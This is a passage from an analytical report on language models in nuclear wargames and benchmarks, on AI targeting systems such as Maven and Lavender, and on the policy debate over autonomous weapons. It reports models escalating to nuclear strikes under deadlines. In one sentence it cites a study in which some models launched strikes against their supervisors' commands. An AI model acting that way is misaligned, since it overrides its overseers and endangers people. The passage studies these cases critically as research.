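The largest change in behaviour was between games with and without deadlines. Nine games could run for 40 turns, and the other twelve had a deadline between turn 12 and turn 20, though half of those finished well before it. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was losing on the last turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Payne suggests that OpenAI's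 safety training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to use force, but that certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. Payne acknowledges that this is a guess, because outsiders can't inspect the training.

The games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the story more than the deadline, and Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the two effects. The minerals contest is some evidence that the deadline mattered, since GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons there even though nobody's survival was at stake.

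### A benchmark of 380,000 answers

In August 2026, researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test with a much simpler format. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team put different real countries in the decision-maker's role, added sentences that raised the pressure, and gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Each scenario is a single multiple-choice question, with no opponent and no territory to win. In the escalation scenarios, the model can recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

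The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers on escalation. Nuclear use alone made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. This seems to contradict Payne's finding that the taboo on nuclear use was weak.

Much of the contradiction comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had a 1.9 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the highest rate in the benchmark, the chance of at least one in a game would be

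1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 0.45

Almost half the games would then include nuclear use, even though the players avoided it in 98 per cent of their choices. The rate per choice in Payne's games can be estimated from his tables, which list 28 choices of 450 or higher made before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had made another such choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices, or 11 per cent, and some of those were threats. The models in Payne's games were still more willing to use nuclear weapons than those in the benchmark, but the difference was much smaller than the figures of 95 and 2 per cent suggest.

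Both studies found that models readily make nuclear threats and that pressure can change their behavior. Jensen and colleagues added statements that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The rate of nuclear threats and use then rose by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, the only model in both studies, and by 8.3 points for DeepSeek. Five of the eight models showed no significant change.

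The country making the decision mattered more than these sentences. Averaged across models, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ, and Pakistan, for instance, threatens early use.

Their most worrying result for anyone who wants advice from a model is that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, although the researchers changed only the order of the options. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency is also a reason to be careful with Payne's comparisons between models. Gemini reached 450 in 11 of its 14 games and GPT-5.2 in nine, a difference that could easily disappear if they played again.

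### Do the games produce the escalation?

A model that uses nuclear weapons in Payne's game may just be playing it well. Territory decides the winner, and the more forceful side gains it. A concession can gain territory only if the opponent concedes even more, which may be why no model made one. GPT-5.2 described territory as "the only victory metric". A real leader would also care about casualties, allies and what happened afterwards.

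In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. They loosened the rules, letting the players set their own aims and make any move they could describe. The players avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again. In a third version, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis led to nuclear use.

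League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they can't say whether their results differ from Payne's because of the free moves or the missing goals. But all three versions allowed free moves, so within their own game the goal is the more likely cause. This should give a commander little reassurance, because a military order always contains a goal and often a deadline, as in "Stop the brigade from crossing before Friday."

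Giving models a fixed menu of actions may also affect what they choose. A third of the actions on Payne's menu are nuclear. Jensen and colleagues tested their benchmark's menu by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and usually proposed a mixture of the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Of the 40 alternatives they proposed across all subjects, 28 were close to what the same model usually chose, eight were more restrained and four were more forceful. The menu therefore left out some answers but did not push the models strongly towards force, and nobody has run the same test on Payne's menu.

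Small changes to a model's prompt or settings can change the results a great deal. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with the small model Mistral-7B, adding fewer than 50 words that asked it to think about ways to de-escalate. Its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and its few nuclear strikes disappeared. Making its answers less random lowered the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But if so few words can reduce escalation this much, a carelessly worded prompt might increase it as much. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that did nothing would have scored well.

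Others blame the texts the models learned from. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie argue that writing on nuclear strategy contains far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and rarely publish their private doubts. This explanation is plausible, and Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar, but no one has tested it by changing the training texts. Panda and Reddie's main objection is that games between models provide evidence about models rather than people. That is a good reason not to use the games to predict what a president would do, but the objection doesn't apply to predicting what a machine would do.

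Developers have since replaced the models in the 2024 studies, and Payne expected those in the tournament to be replaced soon too. Newer models aren't automatically more restrained. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 later models. Some of them launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' commands, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger. But no percentage from these studies should be read as a forecast of what a current model would do.

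### Strategic reasoning and lawful targeting

The games are fairly good evidence that language models can reason about strategy. The models weighed aims against risks, formed expectations of their opponents and changed their plans when time was running out. Some of this may be repeated from their training data. When League and Dawson ran games set in the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. But Payne's minerals contest does not appear in any history book, and GPT-5.2 still reasoned correctly about what the last turn implied.

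These studies don't test Roff's claim that a weapon able to apply targeting law would have to make strategic choices. The researchers gave the models a government's strategic role from the start, deciding how much force to use, and never asked them to find a lawful target, as a targeting staff would. In Rivera and colleagues' game, an action specifies only the country it is aimed at. Payne's menu includes a nuclear strike on "a military target" without specifying which one.

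GPT-5.2 came close to the language of targeting law when it described its nuclear strikes as limited to military targets and away from population centres. But the game had no map of towns and depots, so there was no way to check whether the model could tell them apart. The model also wasn't asked to estimate how many civilians a nuclear strike on a depot would kill, an estimate that proportionality would require.

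A direct test of Roff's claim would check whether models can choose lawful targets without knowing the plan for the wider campaign. Researchers could order several models to stop a brigade at a river, and give them the rules on attack and a map of bridges, fuel depots and villages. Half the models would also receive the commander's plan for the rest of the campaign. Military lawyers who had the plan, but didn't know which models had seen it, would judge whether each target was lawful. If the models without the plan chose lawful targets just as reliably, Roff's argument would lose its central premise. If they made more unlawful choices, or could avoid them only by asking what the campaign was for, that would be the first experimental evidence for the argument.

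## AI-generated targets in real wars

Nobody has run that experiment, but armed forces already use software to propose targets, and some of it now includes language models. The United States and Israel both formally require a person to approve each target. It is harder to find out whether that person still makes the choice, because governments keep most of the relevant records secret.

### Project Maven in Syria and Somalia

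The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google helped develop software that finds and labels objects such as vehicles in the footage. Google withdrew the next year after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. At this stage Maven mostly labeled objects on a screen, and people decided what to do about them.

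A label could still lead to an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's role was limited to detecting a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander decided to call in an attack on it. The attack killed two farm workers and blew off the right arm of a third, named Barakat, whose claim the US military later rejected.

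The investigation is mainly about Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Airwars had been recording alleged American strikes there since 2007, so it could compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
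|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike (minimum) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. Finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes, so the figure of 35 matters even if the software made each strike more accurate.

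But in March 2017, President Trump also designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and civilian deaths.

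The comparison is harder to interpret because the rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strict rules with loose ones. Comparing only those nine months with the nine months after Maven's arrival would be fairer, but the numbers would be very small. Even in the full two years before Maven, only about nine strikes, or one in seven, had reported civilian casualties. The Pentagon also doesn't disclose which strikes used AI, so there is no comparison group of strikes planned without it. The Intercept, which published the investigation with Airwars, accepts that proving AI's role from a large enough sample is "nigh impossible".

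The study is therefore weak evidence that Maven caused civilian deaths. It does more to challenge Palantir's claim that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, since Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Looser rules could have hidden an improvement, but someone would need data to show that.

According to the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, the programme's first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Bot Mutiny notes that these figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had used drone footage from there for training. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. No public figures show how long officers there spent checking what the software found.

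### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's systems come closer to writing the target list. Habsora, usually translated as the Gospel, recommends buildings and other places to bomb, while Lavender marks people as suspected militants. A third system, Where's Daddy, reportedly alerted officers when a marked man had gone home. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) draws on press investigations to report that the Gospel recommended more sites than any team of human analysts could, including the homes of junior operatives. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system had produced 100 a day.

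In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the best-known account of Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing an attack, often just to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If those figures are right, about 3,700 people were listed wrongly, and one officer could have checked all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

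The Israeli military disputed this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants, and said its analysts examine each target independently. Neither the military nor the officers have published records of how long the checks took. Küsters and Conradie also cite the Utrecht professor Jessica Dorsey, who wrote that only around 90 per cent of the targets identified were legitimate. This implies an error rate of about 10 per cent, the same as the officers gave, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

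If the officers are right, junior reviewers had become redundant in almost exactly the way Roff feared, but their superiors had not. The officers also said that commanders had set a limit on how many civilians could be killed in an attack on a junior militant, and that early in the war it was as high as 15 or 20. The military denied that too. Setting such a limit is a strategic decision, and by the officers' account, people made it and Lavender helped them apply it thousands of times.

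Israel could have used the same software with a lower number or longer checks. Küsters and Conradie similarly blame incentives and institutions more than the technology. They argue that oversight can meet a formal requirement for human approval while leaving officers little real chance to refuse.

### From label to strike on one screen

By the time the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, Maven had grown from labeling video to covering most of the targeting cycle, from finding a target to assessing the damage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the current version, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources of data. A possible target appears in a yellow box. The user selects it, compares the aircraft or missiles that could strike it by time,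 distance and fuel, orders the attack, and watches the result.

Anthropic's language model Claude has supplied some of the newer functions. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An unnamed official at the agency estimated that language models make targeting five times as fast, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, these estimates imply a fiftyfold increase in speed.

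CSIS had unusually good access, but part of its account relies on Palantir's documents and demonstrations. One 2023 demonstration showed functions the company was still planning. Demonstrations can show what an officer could do with the software, but not how much an officer checks each target when hundreds more are waiting.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could ask for a list of targets, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior enemy commanders, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system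 could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said during the war that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". No official has said how long a typical review took. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this is a poor guide to the length of each review, because many officers can work at the same time and staffs may have prepared many of the targets before the war.

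It is also unclear from public descriptions of Maven what "strategic importance" means in practice. The software might just sort coastal missile batteries by range from the fleet after an officer has decided that they matter most, which is clerical work. Or it might estimate how much each battery contributes to Iran's defence and weigh that against a power station or a general, which is the work of a targeting staff.

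### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while other reports put the toll as high as 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, describes a preliminary military finding of an American "targeting error". Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

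The evidence for what went wrong with the intelligence is fairly strong, because several news organizations with their own sources agree on the essentials. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military base, and American records had never been updated to show the change. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* mentions public information about the school and satellite images that showed new walls and a separate entrance. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, others missed the analyst's note, and the relevant systems didn't share information.

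AI's role is less certain. The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, whose sources had been involved in the military's internal review. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. These claims are specific and come from people in a position to know, but the sources are anonymous and the Pentagon has not published the documents that would confirm them.

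The claim that Claude itself picked the school has much less support. Küsters and Conradie call it "increasingly certain", but they cite a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline says that AI "got the blame" and that the truth is more worrying. Defense One (2026) notes that Claude is only one part of Maven. If an official database listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, the school could have ended up on the target list without a language model.

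The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that, according to Pentagon officials, Maven doesn't independently select or remove targets, commanders decide on every strike, and the software can't correct the military's authoritative databases. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The retired general David Petraeus has also said he believes a person made the final decision.

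Since the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more public information and stricter checks on old targets. These changes are compatible with the official account, but they suggest that the software could speed up target lists but did too little to catch outdated entries.

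The findings of the Pentagon's investigation would help distinguish between the remaining possibilities. Members of Congress demanded their release in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described plans to withhold them until after the midterm elections, and by late that month the Pentagon had announced no release date.

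### Would it have happened without Maven?

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) thinks the focus on AI is misplaced. She compares Minab with two earlier American strikes. One hit a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children. The military had misidentified targets long before it had the current version of Maven.

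*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) emphasizes speed more. It argues that AI didn't necessarily create the bad intelligence, but helped turn it into an attack at unprecedented speed and scale, with fewer chances for people to check it.

Both explanations can be true, because more strikes bring more mistakes even if staffs are just as careful with each one. If one target record in a thousand is disastrously out of date, a campaign that strikes 100 targets has about a 90 per cent chance of hitting none with such a record (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), while a campaign that strikes 13,000 would hit thirteen on average.

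A slower pace of strikes on the first day might have saved the school, but only if the site was low on the target list or someone had used the extra time to look at a recent photograph. No public source gives the site's rank on the list.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, autonomy has developed in the final stage of an attack. Both sides jam radio signals, so an operator often loses contact with a drone just before it reaches its target. With terminal guidance, the operator locks on to a vehicle in the video feed, and the drone's software then tracks it and steers the rest of the way, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise a drone's success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

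A drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has picked the target. It is close to an ideal force multiplier, since more of the drones hit the target the operator chose.

Manufacturers could let the software choose targets as well, but those who have spoken publicly are wary. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Matviyuk of the Ukrainian company Aero Center says that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone companies in the article keep a person in charge of the final strike. Livingstone also cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Newer software may do much better, but camouflaged guns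 are still hard to see.

This is weak evidence of what soldiers do. Companies have a commercial reason to sound responsible, and a unit under heavy jamming might use a drone more freely than its maker recommends. There are no reliable public figures on how long operators spend checking a target before they lock on, or on how many attacks involved software both selecting the target and completing the strike.

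Ukraine is also collecting the data it would need for more capable systems. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has confirmed that Ukraine uses battlefield data to train targeting models in Delta, its command-and-control platform. President Zelenskyy has reported more than 22,000 robotic missions in three months, and the capture of one enemy position with only drones and ground robots. These reports do not show which of the machines, if any, chose targets.

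### Lists before weapons

In these wars, headquarters software has taken on broad target selection before weapons have. Weapons such as the Harpy have long attacked on their own, but only against one narrow category of target. Maven and the Gospel can propose many kinds of targets across a whole theatre, which ordinary bombs and missiles can then destroy. At Minab, people set the cruise missile's destination.

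Ekelhof anticipated this in 2018 when she argued for studying autonomous targeting instead of autonomous weapons. Armies have clear reasons to start with target lists. A server at headquarters has more computing power and data than a small drone, a person can catch some of its mistakes before anyone fires, and using it attracts less opposition than using a weapon that kills without approval.

An army could connect Maven to a Ukrainian-style drone that can finish an attack by itself. If Maven then proposed a lorry as a target, only one officer's click would separate the combination from an autonomous weapon. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The click still matters if the officer can look at the lorry,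 ask a question and say no, but it matters much less if the officer has 20 seconds per target and a commander is waiting for the next hundred.

CSIS reports that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "any lawful use" of Claude and to drop terms that restricted fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. The dispute shows that a supplier's contract set part of the limit on what the military could delegate to AI, though it doesn't prove that anyone planned to let Claude fire a weapon.

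### Redundant humans or faster clerks?

The strongest numerical support for Roff's prediction comes from American exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq War that had drawn on more than 2,000. "Redundant" seems a fair word for the roughly 99 per cent of staff who would no longer be needed.

But much of the old work required little judgement. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that before such software his people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that was also true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 people did about as much analysis as 60 people analysing full-time. Removing the drudgery would then explain nearly all the reduction in staff. It wouldn't explain how 20 people did the work of the remaining 60, so either their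 analysis became faster or the software did some of it. Cukor's percentages are rough, and an exercise is easier than a war, but the calculation is a reasonable guide to how far each side is right.

Even if AI only speeds up existing work, that speed can also change how an organization makes decisions. A civilian-harm specialist who needs two hours to study a building can fit into a process that takes a day, but not easily into one that takes ten minutes. The commander can approve the target before the specialist has finished, without abolishing the specialist's authority. Central Command could instead use the time that faster software saves to check fewer targets more thoroughly, and some of its changes since Minab seem to do that.

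In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) worry instead that neither the people nor the machines may be doing strategy. They borrow the historian Martin van Creveld's distinction between efficiency, which saves time and labour, and efficacy, which achieves the aim of the war. An army that measures what its sensors can count will become better at finding targets, but it may not ask why the enemy fights or what would make them stop. In Iraq in 2003, precision strikes failed to kill the senior leaders they targeted and killed more than 100 bystanders. In Afghanistan, years of industrial-scale targeting did not stop the Taliban from retaking the country.

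These failures had many causes, and Barrett-Taylor and Wilde don't show that a better strategy with fewer targets would have won. But their argument fits the Iranian figures well. A government that reports striking 13,000 targets has told us how much it has done, but very little about whether it is closer to achieving its aims. If a program ranks the next day's targets by how closely they resemble valuable targets in its data, and officers approve them just because they are on the list, the ranking sets the campaign's priorities, even though no commander chose them and the program doesn't understand them as strategy.

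Disclosing time-stamped records would settle some of this, because they could show how long officers spent on each target and how often they refused one. Comparing those records with later evidence would show how many bad targets the officers caught. The records couldn't settle Roff's main claim, because it concerns a weapon that can follow targeting law by itself, and nobody has shown that Maven, Lavender, the Gospel or a Ukrainian drone can do this. Maven's operators say that it can't correct a false entry in their databases, and a drone that follows a lorry after losing its radio link can't judge whether destroying the lorry is worth the lives of the people beside it.

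## What governments have agreed about delegating force to machines

Even if a machine could make that judgement, a government could still insist that a person make it. Most official policies keep the decision to use force, and responsibility for the consequences, with humans, but few specify who has to choose the target.

### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) replaced a 2012 version that was the first national policy on autonomous weapons. Its central rule is that such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level depends on where a weapon operates. A 2018 American paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's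 *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that the level can also differ between functions of the same weapon.

The directive doesn't prohibit any type of weapon or contain the words "human in the loop." But many people, including some senior American officers, think that it bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop for every attack. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls both beliefs myths. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, so he has an interest in defending it, but its text supports him on both points.

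The directive does require three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check that the weapon has passed a legal review and realistic tests, and that it will finish its attacks within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions. A weapon that can't meet those limits must stop or ask an operator for further input. Whether a weapon needs this approval depends mainly on how precisely a person has picked the target.

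| System | Status under the 2023 directive | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a lorry an operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, with an operator supervising | Autonomous, but exempt because it defends a crewed ship against objects | No |
| Munition that hunts one type of radar | Autonomous, because a type of target isn't a "specific target group" | Yes |
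| Armed system ordered to stop a brigade at a river | Autonomous | Yes |
| Headquarters software that proposes targets | Outside the directive, or semi-autonomous if it is part of a weapon system | No |

The categories are hard to apply when targets move. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, which may not have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person selected the targets.

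### Which decision stays with the commander

Horowitz describes a future uncrewed aircraft with orders to attack enemy bombers. A commander authorizes the mission and is accountable for it, while the aircraft identifies the bombers and fires. In another example, a pilot fires a missile that uses computer vision to find its own target, and nobody can stop it after launch. In both cases, Horowitz considers it enough that people exercise their judgement before the attack.

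These are easy cases, because someone has already decided that enemy aircraft are worth attacking. The river system would also meet Horowitz's description, since a commander would authorize its mission and answer for it. But the system would choose whether to destroy bridges, burn fuel or kill soldiers, and the directive does not expressly reserve that choice for a person.

The approval process comes closest to doing so. Officials approve a weapon for particular missions, surroundings and "target sets", and a substantial change to any of these requires a new approval. Officials would therefore have to accept bridges, fuel depots and troops as possible targets before an army could field the river system. The North Atlantic Council similarly approves broad target categories, but for a particular war. American officials might approve the river system years before anyone knew which river it would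 defend, or what the army would need the bridges for.

Outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review by March 2019, and that an official said in August 2023 that the process had started. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that any one of four officials can now request a waiver, whereas the old wording suggested that they had to agree. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver and, each year until 2029, the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

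American policy is much stricter about nuclear weapons. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because the promise covers the information that reaches the president, it could apply to software that only gives advice. Directive 3000.09 contains no similar promise about the information behind a conventional attack.

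### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking what would prevent harm if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego (2026)).

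Gallego's main concern was the safety of American troops and their allies. If a hastily fielded weapon killed civilians in a country that hosts American bases, that country might close the bases, so an enemy would have a reason to trick the weapon into attacking civilians. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego also asked about protections for troops who use targeting recommendations from AI, so his questions covered the software behind target lists as well as weapons.

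Congress has considered writing some rules itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate proposal with uncertain chances of final passage and a shorter House version that leaves more to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's 90 days to revise its 2023 policy ended in early September. Public reporting doesn't make clear whether it finished, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

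### The 2019 principles

In November 2019, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. The principles are not legally binding, but the United States, Russia and China all accepted them.

Under one principle, people must remain responsible for decisions about using weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another requires accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, including by operating them "within a responsible chain of human command and control". Under a third, interaction between people and machines may take different forms and happen at different stages of a weapon's life.

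These principles require someone to answer for a weapon, but that person needn't have chosen what it attacked. The river system could operate within a human chain of command, with a general above it and drones below it. The principles would then rule out a machine with no commander, but would not stop a machine from doing much of a commander's planning. Roff's 2024 account of control, which relies on rules and authority rather than a person pressing a button, leaves similar room for delegation.

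Governments have since adopted several phrases for the human role. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares them. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states argued for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. The United States has consistently opposed the last phrase, which Horowitz says implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. But a general who approves a mission without knowing what the machine will attack could satisfy a loose reading of any of these phrases.

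### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, a day longer than planned. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a few governments can block a treaty that most others want.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol. They argued that governments hadn't written the existing laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. Jurist reported that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The coalition has also said that 130 countries worldwide support such an instrument.

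The United States wanted five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarizes the US working paper of 4 November. American officials argued that governments could adopt and update voluntary rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it. They also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate.

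The argument about speed is reasonable, but being able to update a rule quickly doesn't mean anyone will. The Pentagon can change its directive at any time, yet it went more than ten years without a major revision. The argument about civilians is a good objection to banning every autonomous weapon, but a weaker one to a treaty like the one the ICRC wants, which would prohibit only some of them.

Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

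The conference gave the CCW's expert group a two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. Governments will decide whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted. The United States got a shorter mandate than it had proposed and no guarantee that the instrument will be voluntary. The states seeking a treaty got a drafting process, but their opponents can still use the consensus rule to block a binding text.

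Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules, and repeated its call for meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### An understanding without a text

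Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks recorded this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026). China's account, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

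Being involved in a decision requires much less than controlling it. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack is involved, and so is a general who launches a system and receives no report from it for a week. Without a text, neither government can point to a commitment that the other has broken, and nobody else can tell whether they agreed to the same thing.

In November 2024, by contrast, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account of their meeting. That commitment isn't a treaty either, but it specifies which decision humans should control.

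### Does a target list count as a weapon?

The directive concerns weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, as does the definition that the CCW's experts agreed on in September 2026. Maven proposes targets for an officer to approve, so it falls outside both if the officer's approval counts as intervention.

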